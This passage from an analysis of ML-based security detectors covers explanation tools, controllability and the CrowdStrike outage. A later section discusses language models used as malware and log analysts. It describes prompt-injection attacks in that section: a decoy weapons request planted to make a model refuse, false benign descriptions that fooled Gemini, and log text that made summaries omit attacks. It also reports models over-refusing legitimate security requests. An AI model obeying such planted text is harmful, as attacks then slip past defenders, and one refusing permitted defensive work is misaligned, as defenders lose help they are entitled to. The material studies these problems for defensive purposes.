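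In a January 2025 editorial note, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report that none of the nine high-scoring network models they examined was credible. Seven are the models from the 2022 study, and only three of the nine detect attacks. They chose the models informally, the note was not peer reviewed, and its authors include Trustee's developers. The note gives good reason to distrust near-perfect scores, but it does not estimate how many published models are flawed.

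Willinger and colleagues also argue against using only interpretable models. Experts often disagree about which features of network traffic matter, so limiting the choice of model could rule out useful ones. They would rather train a complicated model and inspect it through a decision tree. This approach depends on the tree describing the model accurately.

### A perfect imitation with the wrong reasons

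Jacobs and colleagues studied a neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts and reroutes a user's traffic, from other traffic. Trustee reproduced all the model's classifications with a decision tree that used only three of 784 bytes. The tree exposed a flaw in the data. Most VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different information in each class.

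The researchers then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble other traffic. If the network had used the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. Its performance fell to little better than guessing only after they altered the first 128 bytes, which shows that it had many other shortcuts. A tree can thus make the same decisions as a model for different reasons, so a team has to alter the inputs to find out whether the model depends on the features in the tree.

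Kumar and Thing compared Trustee with SHAP on four network detectors, using the Mirai recording on which a simple packet count had outperformed Kitsune. Their agreement score is the share of features on a branch of Trustee's tree that also rank among SHAP's top features for the traffic on that branch. If two of a branch's five features are among SHAP's top features, the score is 0.4. The table also shows fidelity and stability. A fidelity of 1 is a perfect imitation, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Stability is the share of the top ten features that stay the same between runs.

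| Detector | Fidelity of Trustee's shortened tree | Agreement with SHAP | Stability, Trustee | Stability, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| HorusEye | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ENIDrift | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| HELAD | 0.00 | – | 0.20 | – |

Kumar and Thing conclude that the explanations conflict for most of the detectors. But three of the four trees did not imitate their detectors at all, so their disagreement with SHAP is not evidence against SHAP. HorusEye's explanations had the highest agreement and perfect stability, although even its full tree fitted worse than a constant prediction. An explanation can therefore be stable and partly agree with another tool's without describing the detector.

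Only the Kitsune comparison is informative, and its agreement score of 0.17 is doubtful because Kumar and Thing give scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 on three subsets of the data, which average 0.37. The score may also exaggerate the disagreement between Trustee and SHAP. Both pointed to the number of packets exchanged between machines, but they chose slightly different versions of that count, which the score treats as unrelated. Their shared conclusion is consistent with the success of the packet-counting rule on this recording.

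Practical constraints limited the choice of tools. LIME needs probabilities that none of these detectors produced, and LEMNA, a tool built for security models, could not handle their custom designs. Trustee and SHAP ran only after changes to the detectors' code, which a customer without access to that code could not have made.

Subasi and colleagues raise a different objection, that explanations change when a model is retrained. They varied how many examples a neural network processed at a time, the share of data used for training and the training algorithm. Accuracy and similar scores changed by no more than 0.1%, and the MCC by no more than 2%, but the most important features changed each time. They also trained new trees, each on only the top three features from one model. Only one of five such feature sets gave an MCC of at least 0.95 on the 5G data, and four of eleven did on the denial-of-service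 data.

Their conclusion that feature-based explanations have no practical value for security experts goes too far. Two networks can reach the same verdicts using different features, especially when many features carry the same information. In the denial-of-service data, 30 of the 77 features were strongly correlated with another. If an explanation changed along with the model, both versions might be accurate. The experiments show that an analyst should not treat an explanation as a description of the attack, or assume that an earlier explanation still applies after a model update.

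Explanation tools sometimes disagree because they define "important" differently. Subasi and colleagues describe a model whose risk score jumps by 0.9 when traffic passes a threshold and rises gradually, by at most 0.1, with the number of recent attacks. Traffic has the larger effect, so a tool that measures effect size ranks it first. But away from the threshold, a small change in traffic doesn't change the score, so a tool that measures the slope ranks recent attacks first. Both rankings are correct, but an analyst who sees only one can't tell which kind of importance it measures.

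### What analysts and auditors report

People who work in security ask for explanations. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, interviewed six practitioners from banks and consultancies and collected 14 survey responses, eight of them from people in finance. The study covers threat intelligence, the gathering and analysis of information about attackers, which is broader than detection.

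One security officer said people stop paying attention to a model whose alerts they cannot explain. Another said auditors would reject a conclusion if the bank couldn't show how the system had reached it. Half of the survey respondents called trust in AI recommendations a major challenge, and another 29% called it significant. One interviewee complained that nobody tells staff when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured. Disclosing maintenance records and test results would address that complaint, but a chart of features would not.

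The survey had so few participants, many of them senior staff who volunteered, that its percentages cannot represent the industry. Its figures for current use also conflict, since 57.1% of participants rarely use AI tools according to the abstract but use them daily according to the results. The interviews are better evidence of which problems occur than the survey is of how common they are.

In *Explainable AI for intrusion detection systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh (2024) showed nine experts a network detector with over 99% accuracy and LIME explanations. More than half considered it reliable, and a third were uncertain. Such opinions matter for adoption, but they don't show whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a false alarm.

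A misleading explanation can also make people trust a bad model. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts assessed a model designed to help judges make bail decisions. Only 9.1% of those who saw the actual model, which used race and gender, trusted it enough to deploy it. In the two groups that each saw a different explanation hiding this, 70% and 88% did. Bail decisions differ greatly from intrusion alarms, but the result is a good reason not to measure an explanation by how much confidence it inspires. A better test would give analysts a mix of real and false alarms, with and without explanations, and compare their error rates and speed.

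Subasi and colleagues doubt that a list of features helps an analyst decide what to do next. They suggest research on other forms of explanation, including *counterfactual explanations*, which identify a change that would have reversed the verdict. For example, the login-guessing flow might not have caused an alarm if its packets had averaged 400 bytes. Given this explanation, an analyst could check whether short packets are normal for the program involved. The same explanation could help an attacker evade detection if the change was admissible.

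### What attackers gain from explanations

Explanation tools can also help attackers poison training data. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) used them to choose the features and values of a backdoor's trigger. The clean-label attack worked against several kinds of model for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. For Windows, the researchers also built a program that inserts the trigger into real files without breaking them. The defences they tried did not fully stop the attacks, particularly when poisoned files resembled legitimate ones.

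Hiding explanations from a company's own analysts would not prevent this attack, because the attacker runs the explanation tool. Tools such as SHAP need only inputs and the model's responses, so an attacker who can query the detector can produce explanations, and an attacker without that access may be able to use a substitute model. Limiting outsiders' access to scores and the number of files they can test addresses this risk more directly.

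Showing explanations to outsiders is riskier than showing them to analysts. If a public scanning service explained every verdict, attackers would get useful information that they would otherwise have to infer from many queries. Far fewer people see explanations on an analyst's screen, although an intruder inside the company's network might. Publishing the trained model reveals the most, because an attacker can then test changes privately and without limit, as Nasr and colleagues did with the public Magika model.

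Attackers might also try to manipulate what the analyst sees. Kumar and Thing cite work in which small input changes altered a model's explanation but not its verdict. A similar attack on a detector could make a correct alarm look like a false one. But most of that work concerns images, and altered network features may not correspond to any possible traffic. Kumar and Thing say the explanation methods SHAP and Trustee are both vulnerable, but for Trustee they only suggest how an attack might work.

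### Secret keys and secret models

The usual objection to keeping a detector secret comes from cryptography. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. Designs leak, and a cipher that depends on a secret design fails completely once somebody steals or reconstructs it. Open designs also let outsiders find weaknesses before an enemy exploits them.

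This argument supports Carlini and colleagues' advice to test a detector against attackers who know how it works. It is a weaker argument for publishing a trained model, because a learned detector differs from a cipher in three ways.

A cipher's owner can publish its design and keep secret only a short random key that is easy to replace. An ordinary detector has no such key. Its trained parameters determine its behaviour, so publishing them leaves nothing secret. Retraining changes the parameters, and elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment suggests that this can disrupt an attack based on the old ones. But unlike two random keys, old and new parameters learned from similar data are not independent, so attacks may still transfer.

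Second, an attacker can learn something about a detector from every verdict, whereas normal use of a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key. If the only secret were a threshold on one known feature, the verdicts on ten well-chosen inputs could narrow its possible range by a factor of about 1,000. Real models are much harder to reconstruct, but an attacker needs to find only one change that evades detection.

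Cryptographers can publish a cipher because they expect it to withstand attackers who know how it works. Most learned detectors have known weaknesses against white-box attackers, and publishing a detector does not remove them. Keeping its details secret may therefore usefully delay attackers, as long as nobody treats secrecy as robustness.

Some detectors come closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal. The secret scrambling of inputs that Google adopted for Magika works somewhat like a key. A monotone detector keeps its guarantee against added content even if the owner publishes every weight, although the weights could still help an attacker decide which evidence to hide.

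The owner of a detection model can let an auditor inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and tell customers its detection rates, false-positive rates and the conditions of its robustness tests, without making the trained parameters public.

### A document scanner with fewer features

Transparency and robustness can also improve together. Senevirathna and colleagues reduced the number of features in a malicious-document detector as part of a development process that uses explanation tools. The detector lost less than 0.7% of its utility (measures such as accuracy and detection rate), while its resilience to evasion improved by 10% to 80%.

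The small loss suggests that the remaining features carried much of the same information, which undermines the argument that robustness must reduce accuracy. Analysts also have fewer features to interpret.

The practical meaning of the 10% to 80% range depends on the starting detection rate. If a detector catches 20% of malware under attack, a relative improvement of 80% raises that to only 36%. A small average loss can also hide a failure to detect one kind of attack. When Roy and Minu limited their models to behavioural features, the average score rose but the models missed all the DNS beaconing. A team that removes features should therefore check the detection rate for each kind of attack, at the same false-positive rate as before.

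## Controllability, automated response and language-model analysts

A detector can be accurate, robust and transparent without being controllable. An analyst who understands why it raised a false alarm still needs a way to stop it from happening again. Suppose two companies buy detectors with the same model, threshold and explanation tool, but only the vendor can adjust the second company's detector. When each company installs new payroll software, both detectors quarantine it and correctly report that it rewrites thousands of files within minutes. The first company releases the program and sets its detector to ignore it on the payroll server. The second company must either wait for the vendor or switch the detector off.

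A neural network that nobody can interpret may still have a good off switch. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) notes that controllability can be important for AI systems that cannot be fully explained. To control such a detector, the operator needs a record of its actions, but not the reason for every verdict. The specification also calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which some laws require.

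### Six controls

The owner of a detector can intervene at several points:

| Control | What it acts on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | all future verdicts | fixing one error changes the verdicts on other inputs |
| Exception | verdicts on chosen programs, machines or addresses | attacks that fit the exception get through |
| Human approval | the action that follows an alarm | the attack continues while the detector waits |
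| Rollback | the model or rules in use | the old version's blind spots return |
| Staged update | how many machines get a new version at once | most machines wait longer for new protection |
| Shutdown | the whole detector | nothing replaces it |

Raising the alert threshold to silence one program's false alarms can also make the detector miss attacks. If payroll software scores 0.94, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 silences the false alarm, but the detector then also misses a login-guessing flow that scores 0.93. Rolling back to last month's model changes future verdicts but doesn't restore files that the newer model deleted, so those actions need a separate undo function.

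ISO/IEC also treats the handover of control from one person or system to another as something to design and test. If the night shift sets a server to require approval and the day shift doesn't know, the response to an alarm may wait for an approval that nobody gives.

### Exceptions and the gaps they open

The detector with a 0.01% false-positive rate raised 199 alarms a day, of which 99 were real. If a backup tool causes 60 of the 100 false alarms, an exception for that tool raises precision from 50% to 71%. If attackers then run five of the 99 detected attacks through the tool, the detection rate falls from 99% to 94%, but precision drops only to 70%, so a team that watches precision alone would hardly notice the missed attacks.

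The size of the gap depends on how the exception identifies the tool. An exception based on a filename covers any program with that name. One based on the file's exact contents is much harder to abuse, but it stops working when the vendor updates the tool, and the false alarms return. An exception for everything the vendor has signed survives updates, but also covers malware signed with the vendor's stolen key. Restricting any of these exceptions to one server and giving it an expiry date limits the damage.

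Robustness tests usually miss this problem because they test only the model, not the exceptions applied to its verdicts. Even a monotone detector loses its guarantee if an attacker can add content that makes a file match an exception.

### How long approval takes

The figures in this example are invented. A ransomware program encrypts 20 files a second on a shared drive with 100,000 files. The detector raises an alarm after 10 seconds, and isolating the infected laptop from the network takes another 2 seconds. If an analyst has to approve the isolation, they take 10 minutes to reach and check the alarm.

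| Response | Time until isolation | Files encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 12 seconds | 240 |
| An analyst approves | 10 minutes 12 seconds | 12,240 |
| Approval needed, but nobody is on duty | too late | all 100,000, after 83 minutes |

Automatic isolation saves 12,000 files here, but it also disconnects machines after false alarms. Let *p* be the precision of the alarms, *H* the harm prevented by acting immediately and *C* the harm done by wrongly isolating a machine until an analyst releases it. Automatic isolation is better on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

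*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If restoring the 12,000 files takes 20 hours of work and wrongly isolating a laptop interrupts one employee for 10 minutes, automatic isolation is worthwhile at any precision above 0.8%. If the machine is a server that 300 people need, the same 10 minutes add up to 50 hours of lost work, and the required precision rises to 71%. A detector with 50% precision should therefore isolate the laptop automatically but require human approval before isolating the server.

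A less drastic action can reduce this conflict. The detector might immediately stop the suspicious program from writing to the shared drive and let the analyst decide on full isolation. This protects the files while the server keeps working for everyone else.

A review of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) lists the time from detection to containment as one of five criteria for judging such systems. The detector caught the attack in all three rows of the table, so a detection rate alone would not distinguish between them.

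### Alarms that attackers provoke

The calculation above treats false alarms as accidents, but attackers can cause them deliberately. If a system locks an account after five failed logins, anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock that colleague out. If a detector blocks the source address of suspicious traffic, an attacker who shares an address with 500 other people can get all of them blocked. Some protocols also let a sender forge the source address, so the detector can block someone who sent nothing.

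In these cases, the detector may be correct that the traffic was an attack, but the response affects the wrong people. A robust detection rate doesn't measure this weakness, because it covers only whether malicious inputs still cause alarms. Lowering the threshold to make evasion harder can also make alarms easier to provoke.

Monotone detectors are particularly vulnerable when an outsider can add content to someone else's harmless file, perhaps through a form whose answers the file stores, because the added content can raise the file's score but never lower it.

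Owners can limit the damage by blocking a single connection instead of a whole address, making blocks expire and requiring approval before blocking important services. They can also cap the number of automatic blocks, although an attacker may use up the cap before starting the real attack. With a cap of 20 blocks an hour, an attacker could provoke 20 alarms, and only an analyst could then block the real attack for the rest of that hour.

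### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

A faulty content update caused the CrowdStrike outage, not a decision by a machine-learning model. The update contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as separate from the AI models on customers' machines. CrowdStrike had defined one type of rule with 21 inputs, but the software on those machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the last input, so the mismatch did no harm until a new rule required the software to read that input.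 The program that checked new rules also assumed there were 21 inputs, so it approved the update. When the software tried to read the missing 21st value, it crashed the whole operating system because part of it ran in the Windows kernel.

Customers could control some updates, but not this one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that they could keep the sensor, the program installed on each machine, one or two versions behind the latest. This also delayed the learned models, which came with the sensor. The behavioural rules arrived separately, and the version settings did not apply to them.

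CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected machines that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online. ISO/IEC uses the term *out of control state* for a system that cannot receive or carry out instructions, and a computer stuck in a reboot loop fits that description. A rollback may therefore fail if the damaged machine has to fetch the correction itself.

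In its analysis of 6 August, CrowdStrike reported several changes:

- New rules go first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period at each stage and a rollback if problems appear.
- Customers can choose where and when to install new rules.
- Since 25 July, the software has checked that an input exists before reading it. CrowdStrike planned to bring this fix to older sensor versions by 9 August.
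- Since 27 July, CrowdStrike's build tools have checked the number of inputs for every type of rule.
- Two outside security firms are reviewing the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the new test procedures and deployment stages as complete. These are the company's own statements about what it changed, and they do not show how well the changes work.

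Releasing the update in stages would probably have prevented most of the damage. The crash happened the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine event, so even a small test group should have revealed it quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

A bad update to a learned model may be harder to catch in a staged rollout. A model that misses more malware doesn't crash anything, and it may even look like an improvement because it raises fewer alarms. A team should therefore run each new model on known malware before moving to the next group. Staging also delays protection for the machines that receive the update last, which matters when a new attack is already spreading.

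### Language models as analysts

Some security teams now give suspicious files and logs to a language model, which returns a verdict and a written explanation. Project Ire is one such system. A language model seems unusually easy to control, because an operator can change its task by writing a sentence and ask follow-up questions about the verdict.

A language model used as an analyst receives the operator's instructions and the evidence it analyses in the same stream of text. Malware authors choose the text inside their files, and intruders choose much of what their activity leaves in a log, such as the usernames they try. *Prompt injection* means placing text in this material to influence the model. The model may follow such text as if it were an instruction from the operator, whereas an ordinary classifier can only misclassify it.

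Language models can also be too slow to contain an attack. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a group of AI agents spent 46 minutes on one modest file with no serious defences. The ransomware in the timing example would encrypt more than 55,000 files in that time. The delay may still be acceptable for files already in quarantine, since a trained analyst can take hours or weeks to confirm a verdict.

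### GuardBreaker and the problem of refusals

In September 2026, *GuardBreaker*, an article on the security company ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, described a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded and installed another piece of malware. It also included a comment that had no effect on what the script did but contained a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon. Language models are trained to refuse such requests.

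ESET concluded that the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. This explanation is convincing because the comment has no other obvious purpose. But ESET's finding does not show that the attempt worked against any product. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), an earlier report on the discovery, names no scanner that the comment defeated.

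The risk depends on what the surrounding system does after a refusal. If it blocks only files that the model classifies as malicious, a refusal has the same effect as a clean verdict, and an attacker can get a malicious file through by stopping the model from answering. A refusal does not indicate whether the file is safe, so the system should hold the file and escalate it to another method, such as a sandbox, and then to an analyst if the result is still unclear. It should do the same when the model times out or returns an unreadable answer.

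Attackers could also exploit escalation by sending thousands of files that cause refusals and fill the analysts' queue. Running cheaper automated checks first would reduce this problem. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Help Net Security that some other security layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET has an interest in this argument because it sells layered security products, but the reasoning makes sense for refusals.

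Models also refuse requests when they are not under attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms, and malware analysis had one of the highest refusal rates.

Making models refuse less often would help defenders, but it could also help attackers. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, says a team responding to an incident can't have a model refusing to help. The article reports that Talos found attackers getting models to cooperate just by claiming to have permission.

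### The Cisco Talos survey

Talos has since looked for malware that contains text aimed at AI analysis. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos found them with CAIRN, a toolkit that searches file metadata without downloading or running the malware.

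The earliest of the four families had a comment falsely describing the script as a harmless mathematical program. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Its spread shows that attackers expect AI analysis, but it doesn't show that the trick works, because copying a comment takes almost no effort.

The best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, and most attempts may do worse. Because this figure comes from tests, it doesn't show how often attackers have fooled security products in real use. The 84 samples don't show how common the practice is either, because Talos searched for such files.

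Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because the model has to be able to read it. The words themselves are detectable, but a filter still has to distinguish them from ordinary text. An explicit order to a language model stands out in a program, whereas a false product description may look like thousands of genuine ones.

### Two controlled tests

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested false descriptions of this kind on three language models. They started with 50 malicious Windows programs, 35 of which Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled correctly. They then added text to those 35 files that gave an innocent explanation for their suspicious features, without changing the executed code. The table shows the verdicts on the altered files, with counts calculated from the published percentages and averages.

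| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Gemini labeled 35 of the 50 original files malicious. Explicit orders to the model changed none of these verdicts to benign, but the false explanation changed 30. A model can therefore resist obvious instructions and still be misled by false claims in the evidence. If only "malicious" counts as an alarm, Gemini's robust detection rate was at most 4 out of 50, or 8%.

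The results for the other two models depend on which verdicts lead to action. If only "malicious" triggers an alarm, GPT missed 25 of the 35 altered files and Claude missed 15. If "suspicious" also leads to further checks, GPT missed three and Claude none. Choi and colleagues rank "unknown" close to "benign" because an analyst takes no immediate action on it. An owner could escalate unknown files instead, and GPT would then have missed none either.

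This does not prove that GPT and Claude are good detectors. Every file in the test was malicious, so a model that called all software suspicious would have done equally well. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other models may have rated some of them below "malicious" before the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the oldest of the three models. The researchers did not run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked, although they left all the executable code unchanged.

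A more sceptical prompt helped but did not solve the problem. When told that attackers control the text in a file and that it should verify any claims the text makes, Gemini gave 15 benign verdicts out of 35, down from 29. Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check these claims before the model sees them. For example, the software can verify a program's digital signature and report to the model whether the claimed vendor signed it.

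The same alterations also made Windows Defender, a conventional detector, miss 10 of the 39 files it had originally detected, probably by changing the file features it checks for.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, ran a similar test with artificial logs of network activity. They added one of four kinds of misleading text to the malicious records and asked GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model, to label each record, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested every combination of attack, task and defence on 120 malicious records.

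The table shows the average success rate over all attacks and tasks, followed by the success rate of the best attack on each task. The defences in the last three rows all mark the log fields as untrusted data. The defence in the third row also filters out suspicious phrases, and the one in the fourth row limits the model to fixed answers instead of filtering.

| Defence | Average | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
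|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked and filtered | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked, fixed answers only | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang call the last defence the strongest because it has the lowest average, but that average includes attacks that almost always failed. Against the most successful attack on each task, filtering did about as well as that defence on summaries and recommendations, and appeared to do better on labels.

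Summaries were the easiest output to manipulate. In the attack that succeeded 96% of the time, the model left out the malicious activity, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called a record benign. A monitoring program that checks only for wrong labels would therefore miss nearly all of these failures.

These percentages may not apply to current models or real logs. Pandey and Bhujang's results show how quickly such evidence can go out of date. A simulated analyst based on earlier research predicted that direct orders would make an undefended model mislabel 92% of malicious records, but the real model mislabelled none.

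### How much authority to give the model

One safeguard is to let the language model raise an alarm's priority but never lower it or close the alarm. An attacker's text then cannot cancel an alarm from another detector, for the same reason that added content cannot lower a monotone detector's score. But the model also cannot remove false alarms, and removing them may be the main reason for using it.

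Suppose the model is allowed to close alarms from the detector that raises 199 a day, and correctly closes 80 of the 100 false ones. If every attacker included text that got the model to close a real alarm 35% of the time, the model would also close about 35 of the 99 real alarms. Analysts would have 84 alarms to check instead of 199, but the share of attacks that reached them would fall from 99% to 64%. This example is pessimistic because most attackers don't include such text.

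The model could instead reorder the alarms analysts check without closing any. In the earlier example, two analysts could check 192 alarms a day, so they would still see most of the real ones, though some would come later. A delay of several hours may not matter much for a quarantined file, but it would matter for ransomware that is still running.

Thapa and colleagues use the term *bounded deployment* for systems with limited permissions, isolation, rollback and human approval. For a language-model analyst, this could mean letting it read logs and suggest exceptions but not create them. If the model could create exceptions, an attacker who fooled it once could gain one that protects every later attack.

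Human approval is weaker protection if the person sees only the model's summary. Help Net Security cites a study in which security professionals using generative AI performed no better than beginners who did not use it, and struggled to notice the tool's mistakes. It also reports research in which teaching people about the risks of AI did not stop them from relying on it too much. An approval screen should show the original log entries and the other detectors' scores beside the model's summary, so that the analyst can notice an attack the summary left out.

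## Why accuracy and robustness are put first, and how to choose a detector

Approval screens, explanations and undo functions require money and staff time, and few buyers can have the best of everything. The usual advice is to compare detectors on accuracy and robustness first, then consider transparency and controllability.

### The argument for this order

The argument has three premises:

1. A detector is worth the harm it prevents by stopping attacks, minus the cost of its false alarms.
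2. Attackers respond to detectors, so the number of attacks stopped depends on detection under evasion as well as detection of unaltered attacks.
3. Transparency and controllability help mainly by improving detection or by keeping it from getting worse.

The first premise is too narrow, because a detector's value also depends on what happens after an alarm and on the damage from the detector's own failures, and controllability heavily affects both. An alarm doesn't stop an attack by itself, and in the ransomware example, the response to the same alarm saved nearly all the files or none of them, depending on who had to approve it. The CrowdStrike outage caused damage without a missed attack or a false alarm.

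The third premise is partly true. If explanations cut the time an analyst needs per alarm from five minutes to four, two analysts could check 240 alarms a day instead of 192 and would find more real attacks with the same model. Adding an exception for a noisy backup tool or rolling back a bad update also improves detection.

But people have other reasons to want transparency and control. If a detector wrongly flags an employee for stealing data, the employee needs to know why and have someone reverse the decision, even if this does not improve the detection rate. Auditors and courts may also ask who was responsible for a block and whether anyone could have stopped it.

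Checking whether accuracy figures are right also requires transparency. An explanation tool helped show that nPrintML's near-perfect score relied on shortcuts. A buyer who compared only the published scores would have ranked that model near the top. Putting accuracy first makes sense only after someone has inspected the model and its test data closely enough to trust the score.

The argument is therefore sound for choosing between two detectors if both have passed such an inspection and their owners can correct and stop them. It does not justify giving up all transparency or control for a detection rate a few points higher. But a readable detector with excellent controls is of little use if it catches only 10% of attacks.

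### How many attackers have to adapt

The second premise raises the question of how much to value robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. In the discussion of evasion, detector A catches 95% of unaltered attacks and detector B catches 85%, at the same false-positive rate. When attackers alter their attacks, 60% of those A would have caught get past it, compared with 10% for B.

Let *q* be the share of attackers who adapt their attacks to the detector, while the rest send theirs unaltered. If every attacker sends the same number of attacks, the overall detection rates are

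A: 95(1 − 0.6*q*)%

B: 85(1 − 0.1*q*)%.

The two are equal when 95 − 57*q* = 85 − 8.5*q*, which gives *q* = 10/48.5, or about 21%.

| Share of attackers who adapt | A detects | B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| 21% | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 38.0% | 76.5% |

This calculation treats all attacks as equally harmful, but attackers who work to evade a detector may also do more damage once inside. If an adapted attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary one, B prevents more harm when *q* exceeds about 2.5%.

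It also treats *q* as fixed, although attackers decide whether adapting is worth the effort. Altering an attack raises its chance of getting past A by 57 percentage points, but past B by only 8.5, so more attackers would adapt if their target used A.

The attack success rates are uncertain too, because a low rate may only mean the testers used a weak attack. If a better attack succeeded against B 40% of the time, the break-even point would rise to 43%. The calculation also covers only the model. If a sandbox catches most of what A misses, A's weakness does less harm.

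### What an intruder needs to evade a network detector

elShehaby and Matrawy set out the conditions for evading a learned network detector in an *attack tree*, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the requirements for reaching it branching out below. Some requirements are alternatives, while others must all be met together.

The tree's two main branches are feature-space and problem-space attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy consider feature-space attacks highly impractical for an outsider, who would need access to the detector's internal processing. Problem-space attackers need access only to their own traffic, but they have to keep the attack working and know what the detector measures.

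Several of these requirements are hard to meet. A network detector sends its alerts to its owner's staff, so an outsider rarely learns whether an attempt raised an alarm. Buying the same product helps an attacker only a little, because each organisation configures it differently. An attacker with enough control over the target's detector to test inputs on it could work by trial and error, and would hardly need sophisticated mathematics.

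elShehaby and Matrawy also reviewed attacks published since 2022 and found three routes that might work in practice, each with a serious drawback:

- **Unguided changes.** The attacker alters traffic without knowing anything about the detector. This is cheap, but some changes make the attack easier to detect.
- **Indirect observation.** The attacker infers the detector's reactions from side effects that are visible from outside. These signals are noisy, and collecting enough of them takes long enough that the owner may notice.
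- **A substitute model.** The attacker practises on a similar detector. The example they examined assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

These assessments rest on judgement and a reading of the literature, not on observations of real intruders. An attacker also needs only one complete path through the tree, so an attack can still succeed when most paths are blocked. But the assessments show that many experiments assume attackers have far too much access. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such research leads to expensive defences that real network detectors may not need.

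elShehaby and Matrawy also cite a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Its academic and industry authors, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, could not identify a real attacker who had used a model's gradients to design an attack. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the paper argues that attackers use simpler methods that still work.

That finding makes white-box tests less important, but *q* also includes attackers who adapt by simpler means, which succeed at a different rate. Suppose simple changes get 20% of detected attacks past A and 5% past B. The break-even point then rises from 21% to 68%, so A is the better choice unless most attackers adapt. A buyer should therefore ask for robustness results against simple changes as well as against the strongest attack.

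### A criminal test laboratory

Attackers have a much easier time with software that protects individual computers, because they can install a copy and test their malware on it. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a laboratory of virtual machines, discovered by the company, where a group tested malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. One machine had no protective software so that the group could compare results.

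AI agents helped write and test the tools, and people reviewed the results and decided what to try next. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that the malware contained no AI. The group built nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos linked the work to ransomware and data theft.

It is much less clear how well the modules worked. The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success after repeated revisions, but the recorded test output did not clearly support the reported success. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, published in June 2026, a Sophos director says that model hallucinations probably contributed to the discrepancy. This case therefore does not provide an attack success rate.

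The case shows that some criminals adapt systematically to commercial products, but not how many. Sophos discovered the laboratory because one of the laboratory's machines had registered under a customer's account and triggered alerts, so a more careful group would have gone undetected. The products also combine learned models with rules and behavioural monitoring, so a successful evasion would not necessarily have fooled a learned model.

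### Counts from security companies

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers running the company's protection software. About 97% were known only from sandboxes and VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service. Most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions.

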